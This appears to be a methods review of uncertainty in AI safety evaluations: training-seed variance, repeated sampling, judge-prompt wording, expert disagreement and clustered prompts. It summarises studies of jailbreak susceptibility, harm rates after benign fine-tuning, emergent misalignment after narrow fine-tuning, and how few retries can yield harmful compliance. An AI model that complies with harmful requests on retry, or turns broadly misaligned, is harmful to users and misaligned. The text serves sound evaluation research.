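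Retraining with the same seed can still produce a different model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated one model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, twice with the original seed. After identical safety training, the original and the two reruns agreed barely more on which harmful prompts to refuse than models with different seeds did. The two reruns differed only because of small, unpredictable variations in how graphics processors do arithmetic. Measured seed variance therefore includes some variation that the seed does not control.

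### Early experiments with BERT

The first large experiments used BERT, an early language model from Google that researchers fine-tuned to classify and compare sentences. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it 2,100 times on four tasks, with separate seeds for the last layer's starting weights and the order of the training data. The weights and the data order contributed about equally to the variance in performance. Some starting weights did well on several tasks. Several teams, including Mosbach and colleagues (2021), then looked for ways to reduce the variance between runs.

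*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) shows that models with similar scores on a standard test can differ widely on a specific kind of example. The researchers fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

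McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many equally good points and that chance determines which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that some of the 100 models used syntax, while others relied on something like a list of the words in each sentence. Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that these two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them.

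Pretraining seeds matter too. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times, with each run taking 4.5 days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. On each model, they built systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured gender bias by how strongly the systems' treatment of "he" and "she" correlated with the share of men and women in each occupation. Accuracy hardly varied between seeds, at 62.6% ± 1.2, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

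Sellam and colleagues then trained each model a little further on text with swapped gendered pronouns, and the correlations fell to between 0.0 and 0.4. This range overlaps the earlier one, so a team that compared one model without the extra training to one from another seed with it could have seen anything from a large improvement to a worsening. Sellam and colleagues instead compared each model before and after the extra training and found an average fall of 0.16 (p = 0.001).

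### Harm rates after harmless fine-tuning

Fraser and colleagues tested directly whether the seed changes a harm rate. They fine-tuned two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two popular sets of everyday questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. Each set had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They trained each of the four combinations of model and dataset with five seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs, or passes through the data. They then scored these 100 saved models on the 440 SORRY-Bench requests. A further experiment with Llama appears to account for the other 50 of the study's 150 models.

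Fine-tuning substantially raised the harm rate in all four combinations, although the training data contained nothing harmful. A team that trained only once would probably have reached the same conclusion.

The size of the increase was less certain. The gap between seeds was widest for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, where the harm rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. The models apparently answered at a temperature of 0.7, so response noise probably contributed to the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If five models all had a true harm rate of 77.5% and each answer were an independent draw, the highest and lowest scores would be nine or more points apart only about 1% of the time. This was the widest gap among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so it overstates the usual spread.

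Temperature had a less robust effect than fine-tuning. Llama's average harm rate was higher at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges over the five seeds overlapped considerably. Fraser and colleagues point out that a team with only one trained model might have concluded otherwise. For Mistral, temperature made no discernible difference. The same trained models answered at both temperatures, so comparing each model with itself across temperatures would be a more sensitive test than comparing the two ranges.

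Seed variance may also explain a disagreement between earlier studies. One found slightly less harm after five epochs than after one, and another found that harm generally rose with more epochs. Averaged over five seeds, harm either rose or stayed level with more epochs. Because seeds differed by up to nine points, single runs could easily give conflicting results about a small trend.

A further experiment fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, again with five seeds. Its harm rate was much lower than after training on the original answers, so most of the damage came from the new content in those answers and not from fine-tuning itself.

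Fraser and colleagues report the lowest and highest of five scores, but this range is a poor predictor of another run's score. If the runs are independent, a sixth has a one in three chance of falling outside it. Their models were also small, and an automatic judge labelled the responses.

Results vary among other safety studies that repeated training. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with three data recipes and two seeds, and compared the seeds after each of up to 12 epochs. Between seeds, the share of unsafe responses to harmful requests never differed by more than 2.3 percentage points, while the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused differed by up to 8 points. The main effects of the training data were much larger than either difference. Seed variance in one score is therefore a poor guide to seed variance in another, even for the same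 models.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained one configuration twice and got refusal rates of 20% and 40%. The test had only ten prompts, so the difference is two refusals. If both models had a 30% chance of refusing each prompt, they would differ by at least two refusals nearly half the time. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of retraining from response noise.

To separate the sources of variation, Chang and colleagues took models pretrained on 25 data mixtures, with three seeds per mixture, and ran the same safety training on each model with two different seeds, producing 150 models. The data mixture accounted for about half of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests, the pretraining run for about a third, and the safety-training seed for about a fifth, though the intervals around these shares are wide. The models had only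 a billion parameters, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model, where 150 training runs would be unaffordable.

### Seeds in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning. In the best-known example, a model trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The choice of seed could greatly affect the results, because the training data contain nothing about the behaviour that researchers measure, but few studies report results for each seed.

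*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares two models trained on insecure code with different seeds. One gave misaligned answers 4.25% of the time and the other 1.75%, compared with zero for the untouched model. Their intervals, 0.25–11.75% and 0–4.25%, overlap so much that the seeds may not differ at all. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, plots three seeds for each version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on good or bad advice. Misalignment emerged only after bad advice. This is reasonable evidence that the effect does not depend on one lucky run, but three seeds give only a rough idea of how much its strength varies.

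The broadest comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), used one seed throughout. It fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and ranked the models by how much their misbehaviour increased, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible). Its confidence intervals cover only the choice of test questions, so the paper describes the separations between models as "lower bounds on the total uncertainty".

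This caveat affects some of their rankings much more than others. Suppose retraining with a new seed changed each result with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging over 13 datasets would reduce this to about 0.014 per model, or 0.02 for the difference between two models. The gap of 0.26 between the two most susceptible models is far larger than that. The third and fourth are only 0.016 apart, so new seeds could reverse their order even though their published intervals do not overlap.

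Domingues and colleagues also trained harmless control models with the same seeds as the misaligned ones, and they argue that training randomness therefore can't explain the differences. That conclusion is too strong. A shared seed gives both runs the same starting weights and question order, which probably removes some of the noise, but the training answers differ, so the runs soon diverge. A seed that happens to produce a mild result with one dataset may not do so with the other.

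Some surprising results have causes other than seed variance. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that 40 examples of safe financial advice were enough to repair a misaligned model, which then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the unsafe ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again. Averaging over more seeds would not have exposed the effect of length, because every run used the same mismatched data.

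The choice of questions can matter as much as the seed. Most studies use a set of eight questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code scored zero on these questions, averaged over the eight models, but gave more discriminatory answers on a larger test. Both tests used the same trained models, so the seed did not cause the difference.

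Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for runs that had learned their narrow task equally well but differed in broad behaviour. They trained one model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules and searched for pairs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better alignment. The largest such gap between runs shrank steadily as they tested on more questions, so much of the apparent difference was measurement noise. This is some evidence that emergent misalignment varies less between runs than the grammar of McCoy's models did. But this experiment varied the learning-rate schedule rather than the seed, and used only one dataset.

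### How seeds, prompts and responses combine

Wang splits the variance of a fixed model's score into one part from prompts and one from responses. Retraining adds two more. Suppose researchers train S models with one recipe, give all of them the same n prompts, and collect K responses from each model to each prompt. The variance of the average harm rate is:

σ²_seed/S + σ²_prompt/n + σ²_seed×prompt/(Sn) + σ²_response/(SnK)

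The first term reflects how much the models' overall harm rates differ, and the second reflects how much the prompts differ in difficulty for the average model. The third covers prompts that are unusually hard for particular models, and the fourth response noise. The terms can be added if the four effects are independent and average to zero, which Messing also assumes when dividing up errors from prompts and judges.

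For example, suppose a recipe produces models with an average harm rate of 8% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between seeds, so σ²_seed is 0.0009. A single harmful-or-harmless label at that rate has a total variance of 0.0736. Let prompts account for 0.030 of the rest, the combination of seed and prompt for 0.010, and responses for 0.0327. These values are only illustrative. With one response per prompt, the formula gives:

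| Trained models | Shared prompts | Labels needed | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.1 |

With one trained model, the standard error is at least 3 points however many prompts the researchers use, because adding prompts doesn't reduce the first term. Training more models doesn't reduce the second term, so the standard error with 100 prompts is always at least 1.7 points.

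When expert labels are scarce, giving each model different prompts works even better. If ten models each answer a different set of 100 prompts, the 1,000 labels cover 1,000 prompts and the standard error falls from 2.1 to 1.3 points. To compare two recipes, researchers can use the same 1,000 prompts for both.

The formula also shows why the raw spread between seeds can exaggerate their real differences. If every model answers the same prompts, the variance of their scores includes both the seed term and the noise from testing on a limited set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured this by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited one, so most of its apparent seed variance came from the particular test sentences.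 The larger model's figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its seed variance was real.

Researchers who have several seeds can estimate the combined uncertainty with the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples the seeds and the test examples separately. Sellam and colleagues introduced it alongside their 25 models and used it to check whether pretraining BERT from scratch on the text with swapped pronouns reduced bias more than the brief extra training did. The observed difference was 0.064. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, resampling only the examples gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132, so ignoring either source of uncertainty made the evidence look stronger than it was. However, any bootstrap is unreliable with only a few seeds, as Colas and colleagues' false positives with five seeds per group showed.

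### Why new answers can't replace new training runs

Collecting more answers from one trained model takes far less compute than retraining it. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models to give safe but more helpful answers to sensitive questions. They lacked the resources to retrain them all with several seeds, so they took two of the trained models and generated five sets of answers to the same 50 prompts. The share of answers that the judge preferred to the original model's varied by only a few percentage points, much less than the improvements they report for most models.

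In the formula, S is still 1, and the spread between repeated sets of answers reflects only the last term. In the worked example, that spread would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points with 100 prompts, while the full standard error for the recipe is 4.0. Manoranjan and colleagues conclude that sampling noise alone does not explain their results, but they acknowledge that their check "does not substitute for multi-seed retraining".

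### How many seeds a significance test needs

With few training runs, some tests can't produce a significant result at the usual 0.05 level. A permutation test assumes that two methods are equivalent, so every way of assigning the scores to the methods is equally likely. With three runs of each method, there are 20 ways to assign the six scores. Even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the reverse assignment is just as extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

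With four runs per method, there are 70 ways to split the runs into two equal groups, so the p-value can be as low as 2/70, or 0.03, but only if every run of one method scores higher than every run of the other. If the worst run of the better method falls just below the best run of the other, p rises to 4/70, or 0.06.

If the runs are paired, for instance by applying both methods to the same set of pretrained models, the test can swap method names only within each pair, which allows 2^S arrangements for S pairs.

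| Runs per method | Smallest two-sided p, separate runs | Smallest two-sided p, paired runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran into this limit. Mitra used an automated search for prompts that get past the safeguards of four generations of Google's Gemma models, with three seeds per generation. With every seed, the search succeeded more often against Gemma 3 than Gemma 2. The first version of the paper reported p-values of about 0.03, which are impossible with three seeds per group. The code had failed to count some rearrangements equivalent to the observed split. Mitra withdrew the values and now describes the pattern as consistent but not statistically significant. The seeds in this study controlled the search, not the training of the Gemma models,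 but the same limit applies to training seeds.

A t-test can give a smaller p-value with three runs, but only by assuming that the scores are normally distributed. Three runs are too few to check this assumption, which can be badly wrong when models fall into distinct groups, as McCoy's did. A design that can reach significance may still have little power. With a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, detecting the 4-point gap between recipes A and B with 80% power would take about nine runs of each, even with unlimited prompts and perfect labels.

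### One released model or a training method

Sellam and colleagues distinguish the artifact, a particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. Seed variance is irrelevant to a claim about the artifact, such as that a released model's harm rate is below 5%, so a developer testing that claim can spend the whole budget on prompts and labels.

A claim about the procedure needs a wider interval. In the running example, the interval for the difference between models A and B was −2.6 to 10.6 points. If each recipe's harm rate has a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, the interval for the difference between the recipes runs from about −6.6 to 14.6. The developer can't estimate that standard deviation from one run of each recipe, so they have to use an estimate from other experiments.

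A developer may also train several models and release the safest. This is a sensible use of seed variance, but the chosen model's observed harm rate will be too low, because it is partly due to luck. In the worked example, the best of ten models tested on 100 prompts would have an observed harm rate of about 2.4% and a true rate of about 4.2%. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* selected the top 15% of the smaller BERT models on one set of examples and found that they beat the average on another set by only 0.09 percentage points. The developer therefore needs new prompts to measure the chosen model's harm rate.

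Evidence about one model also weakens when the developer retrains it. Chang and colleagues found that two models with the same pretraining run but different safety-training seeds failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98. For models from different pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.81. A list of known failures is therefore likely to remain useful after a new round of safety training, but less so after the developer pretrains the model again.

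When a developer publishes a model's weights or a fine-tuning recipe, every user who trains with them does so with a new seed. The chance that a seed produces an unacceptable model may then matter more than the average harm rate over seeds. If none of five training runs produces an unacceptable model, the 95% upper bound on the share of seeds that would is 45%. To bring that bound below 5%, researchers would need 59 runs, all of them acceptable.

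## Repeated measurements of one model

Researchers can repeat a measurement without retraining the model by running the same prompts again, having a different judge or different experts label the same responses, or drawing new prompts from the same source. Changing only one of these at a time shows how much each contributes to the uncertainty in a harm rate.

### Asking the same prompt again

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) put 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, another public benchmark. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. These seeds control the random choice of words in a response, not the model's training. An LLM judge labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

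Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests received more than one label over the 20 responses. Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Instability also varied by topic. Fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label for 89% of the 112 copyright requests and for none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

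The judge itself caused some of the changes. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests, and the judge gave inconsistent labels to the identical responses for nine of these requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with only one of 643 requests.

Larsen then checked how well a single response represents all 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, a randomly chosen response had the same label as the majority for 92.5% of requests. Agreement with the majority of five responses at the same temperature was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are a little too high because the chosen response is also one of the votes. If a model refused a request exactly half the time, a single response would still match the majority of five about 69% of the time.

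Taking the majority label of three responses raised agreement with the full set from 92.5% to 95.1%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%. Larsen therefore recommends at least three responses per prompt, and more at higher temperatures. This is good advice for finding out what a model usually does, but the majority label can be the wrong target for a safety evaluation.

Suppose a model responds harmfully to each of 100 prompts 5% of the time. If evaluators sample one response per prompt, they would expect five harmful responses, matching the 5% harm rate users would experience. They would almost certainly label all 100 prompts safe if they used the majority label of 20 responses to each prompt. By Larsen's measure, the single responses would be 95% reliable, and the 5% counted as errors would be the harmful ones. To estimate a harm rate, evaluators should average the labels of repeated responses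 instead of taking a majority.

If users can retry, the relevant quantity is the chance that at least one of several attempts produces a harmful response. For a prompt with a harm rate of one in twenty, this chance passes 50% after 14 attempts. Larsen found that at least one of the 20 responses complied fully for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. For half of these 454, an attacker would need about two attempts or fewer on average. This figure excludes combinations with no full compliance in 20 responses, which would happen 36% of the time for a request with a true rate of one in twenty. Including every request that can eventually succeed would therefore raise the typical number of attempts.

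Larsen also suggests low temperatures for safety-critical uses because the models' decisions are more consistent, but more consistent decisions are not necessarily safer. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because the responses were less coherent.

### Changing the judge's instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the responses fixed and changed only the instructions to the judge. Six models each answered the 400 HarmBench requests once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses with 12 different prompts. All 12 define a harmful response as one with specific, actionable information that would enable the behaviour in the request. Half ask the judge to assess each claim separately, and the other half ask for an overall assessment. Within each half, half of the prompts also give the judge an expert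 persona. Each of the four combinations has three wordings meant to be equivalent.

The table gives the harm rates of three of the models under four of the prompts.

| Instructions to the judge | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert persona, second wording | 13.3% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Claim by claim, expert persona, third wording | 33.3% | 12.1% | 5.2% |
| Overall, no persona, second wording | 20.3% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
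| Overall, no persona, third wording | 37.5% | 17.5% | 5.2% |

DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 judge prompts, although the judge read the same responses each time. Most of this range came from rewording, as two prompts with the same structure and persona could differ by 20.1 points.

An ordinary confidence interval accounts for the choice of requests but not for the wording of the prompt. With about 400 responses, the Wilson interval for DeepSeek V3 is roughly 10–17% under the most lenient prompt and 33–42% under the strictest. The 12 scores have a standard deviation of 8.8 points, while the standard error from the choice of requests is only about 2.2. If a team had picked one of these prompts at random, its combined standard error would be about 9 points, nearly all of it from the wording.

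A stricter prompt affects some models more than others, so using the same judge for every model doesn't solve the problem. In the table, Kimi K2.5's harm rate is 0.7 points above GPT-4.1's under the first prompt and 12.3 points above it under the last. Across the 12 prompts, DeepSeek V3 was always the least safe and MiniMax M2 was nearly always the safest, but the models in between often changed rank.

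Copyright requests were again the least stable. They made up a quarter of the benchmark, and their average harm rate moved by 39.6 percentage points between prompts, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other category. An evaluation of more dangerous requests might therefore vary much less in absolute terms. But the average harm rate for chemical and biological requests was only 5.5% and still moved by 4.3 points, so wording could matter a good deal in relative terms.

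Zhang can't say which prompt is most accurate, because no human labelled the responses. The 12 prompts are also not a random sample of those that evaluators might write. A team that has checked one prompt against expert labels has more reason to use that prompt than to average over all 12.

In a further experiment, Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models. GLM-5 gave the highest average harm rate, 14.2%, but it received only the third wordings. With those same wordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had given an average of 17.0%, so GLM-5 was probably the more lenient of the two.

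### Swapping whole scoring methods

What counts as harmful also varies between benchmarks. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the prompts of five popular benchmarks, including StrongREJECT, from their scorers. A scorer consists of the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for harm. They generated one response per prompt from each of 13 open models and ran every scorer on every set of responses.

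The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark had the most extreme scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe. It classified 97.4% of responses to the benchmark's own prompts as unsafe. On the same prompts, StrongREJECT's scorer classified about 45% as unsafe, and JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, about 12%.

The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 points when only the scorer changed and 9.9 points when only the prompts changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive. The scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and some of the models are variants of one another.

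As in Zhang's experiment, the safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, while those in the middle moved. A model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud but not on privacy, where scorers disagreed about whether explaining how someone could misuse surveillance cameras is harmful in itself. This disagreement is about the definition of harm, unlike the differences between Zhang's wordings, and averaging over scorers would only obscure it.

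Human labels can show which judge is closest to a chosen standard. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three LLM judges with a human consensus on responses to users with signs of psychosis. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini scored 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56.

### Disagreement between experts

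The largest data set on expert disagreement comes from HealthBench, where 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements about whether responses met particular medical criteria. Most cases had two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) attributes 2.4% of the variance in these labels to some physicians being more lenient than others and 15.8% to some criteria being harder to meet. It interprets the remaining 81.8% as disagreement about particular cases.

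That interpretation overstates the disagreement, because their model has no term for real differences in quality between responses judged on the same criterion. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. If two physicians give different labels to the same case about 22% of the time, the variance between labels on one case is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.181, so disagreement accounts for about 61% of it and differences between cases for the other 39%.

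The physicians' share is only 2.4%, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points in how often different physicians would pass the same responses, even though removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 points.

Leniency varied more among the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues. They rated, among other things, how clearly a response set out the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. The stricter one gave high marks only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI. The other was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

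A larger panel would make the average rating more repeatable. Across all ratings, the reliability was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three. By the formula that relates these two figures, it would take nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75, conventionally called excellent. Jafari and colleagues object that such an average may not match any psychiatrist's clinical judgement. That is a good reason to report each expert's harm rate separately, but a developer who needs a single figure will still get a more stable one from more experts.

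Experts can agree much more when they use a detailed scoring form. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations on a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Agreement was 0.77, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although 25% of the ratings still split two to one.

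The form probably explains only part of this consistency. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the evaluation, and they trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. This shows that a team can learn to apply one standard consistently, but not that clinicians elsewhere would choose the same standard.

Estimates of agreement between raters are also imprecise when samples are small. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support responses on three scales. Their agreement on the "Endorse" scale, measured on 60 responses, was 0.40 with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so they might have agreed hardly at all or quite well.

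Some benchmarks remove disagreement before the evaluation begins. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts with PhDs to write 542 biology prompts and sort them by risk. Every prompt passed three rounds of review and needed consensus approval. This makes the right behaviour for each prompt clearer, but readers can't tell from the finished set how often biologists disagree, or learn much from a model's score about how it handles the contested requests that were left out.

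### More responses or more experts per response

A developer with money for 300 expert labels could have one expert label each of 300 responses, or three experts label each of 100. Suppose there are n responses with K labels each, and R experts share the work equally. The variance of the average score is then:

σ²_response/n + σ²_expert/R + σ²_rest/(nK)

The first term reflects real differences between responses, the second differences in leniency, and the third the remaining disagreement. In the HealthBench data, these variances are about 0.071, 0.0043 and 0.106, respectively. The data cover medical criteria that responses failed 23% of the time, so the results illustrate the method but do not predict what would happen with rarer harms.

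| Responses | Labels per response | Standard error, 3 physicians in all | Standard error, 30 physicians in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 4.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 150 | 2 | 4.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 3 | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |

With a fixed number of labels, labeling more responses once each always gives a smaller standard error than labeling fewer responses several times each, because the product nK stays the same and only the first term changes. But spreading the work over more physicians helps far more. Thirty physicians who label 10 responses each give a much more precise result than three who label 100 each, at the same cost per label.

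This applies to one model's score. When the same experts label the responses of models A and B, a strict expert raises both harm rates, and much of the difference in leniency between experts cancels when the rates are compared. It may not cancel completely, since the psychiatrists in Jafari et al. disagreed more about how GPT-5 described its limits than about how any other model described its own.

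The best number of reviews per case also changes if prompts take a long time to write. The JHealthBench-L plan allowed twice as long to write a case as to review it. With that project's 80 physician-hours and the HealthBench variances, and ignoring reviewer leniency, 80 cases with two reviews each give a standard error of 3.9 points, while about 107 cases with one review or 64 with three give 4.1. The project's planned two reviews per case are therefore slightly better than one or three.

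In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the same choice with simulations based on real ratings. They simulated one model whose answers followed the distribution of human ratings and another whose answers were somewhat worse, then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to detect the difference. One of their data sets, DICES, has 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety.

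The best design depended on the measure. For accuracy, which is how often a model matched the most common human rating, 1,000 ratings were enough on DICES, with one rater per conversation. For total variation, which compares the model with the full spread of human opinion, 500 ratings were enough, but with 80 raters per conversation. One or a few raters per item usually worked best for accuracy, but 100 worked best on a data set with 12 categories.

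Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, their summary for Google Research, that the usual three to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. This applies mainly to measuring the spread of opinion. For agreement with a majority vote, they too recommend more items. With 80 raters per conversation, 500 ratings cover only about six conversations. That may be enough to tell two artificial models apart, but it can't represent the range of requests a safety evaluation has to cover.

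*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparisons could be most reproducible with as many as 100 ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) instead examined whether repeated studies rank systems in the same order. For the same total number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

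Most of these simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, instead tracked which rater gave each rating. On a set of social media comments that raters had labelled in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The raters in these data sets were mostly members of the public. A safety evaluation often has fewer than ten experts who each label many responses, so ignoring who gave which label could be at least as misleading there.

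### Drawing prompts from fewer templates

Related prompts create a design effect, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how large it can be. The main test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants with different names and numbers. A small mathematics model answered the problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew samples of 100, varying the number of templates they came from. The table gives the standard deviation of the score and the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals, which treat the problems as independent.

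| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about equally wide in every row, so a reader couldn't tell from a report of the last design that its interval misses the true value half the time. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. At that correlation, the design effect formula implies that 100 problems from ten templates are as informative as about 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten problems per template reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

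Qiu also tested whether a developer could predict this loss of precision in advance. Using pilot data from 15 of the original questions behind the templates, Qiu predicted that the standard deviation would be 3.49 times as large with ten templates as with 100. The measured ratio on the other 85 questions was 3.52. Both ratios are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and single predictions were off by up to 16%.

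The simple design effect formula predicted a ratio of only 2.77 because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The 100-template design used a large share of the available templates, which reduced the variation due to chance and made the design more precise than the formula assumes. Evaluators with a small pool of scenarios need to correct for this when they predict a design's precision.

The simple formula worked better than resampling for reporting an interval after the evaluation. Qiu multiplied the width of the ordinary intervals by 2.77, which raised coverage with ten templates to 93% on the questions outside the pilot. Resampling whole templates from the evaluation itself gave 85% coverage, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ.

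On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, tasks within a project were much less alike, with a typical correlation of about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks were only as informative as about 26 drawn at random. Predictions based on ten earlier systems' published results were within 3% of the typical increase for the other systems, and predictions based on three were nearly as accurate.

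Both benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, so applying these results to harmful requests is an inference. But safety evaluators often build prompts in a similar way, for example by putting many requests into the same jailbreak template or changing details in one clinical case. If 100 such prompts came from ten families of ten, the correlations from Qiu's two benchmarks would make them equivalent to between 13 and 75 independent prompts. A developer could narrow this range with labelled results from earlier models on the same families. However, even on the same programming tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most systems, so an earlier model gives only a rough estimate for the next one.

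## Calibration measured on real classifiers

On real data, nobody knows a classifier's true calibration error. Researchers can still check whether a conclusion, such as one classifier being better calibrated than another, still holds when they change the bins, the number of labels or the training seed. In several studies from 2026 that report such checks, some conclusions hold up well and others nearly disappear.

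### Fewer labels

Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, measured how ECE changes with sample size on WinoBias, a set of sentences that pair occupations with "he" or "she". A model's prediction is the pronoun to which it assigns the higher probability, and it counts as correct if it matches the stereotype that human annotators saw in the sentence. For DeepSeek-8B, the researchers drew 100 random subsets of each size from 771 sentences.

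| Sentences | Mean ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

The mean ECE falls by only 0.023 between 50 and 500 sentences, because chance adds little to the ECE of a badly calibrated model. A perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy would still have an ECE of about 0.17 on 50 sentences with ten evenly filled bins.

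The spread is a bigger problem, because with 50 sentences about 95% of subsets would give an ECE between 0.19 and 0.34. The standard deviation for 500 sentences underestimates the spread across new samples of that size, because two subsets of 500 from the same 771 share about two-thirds of their sentences. Correcting for this overlap raises the standard deviation to about 0.013.

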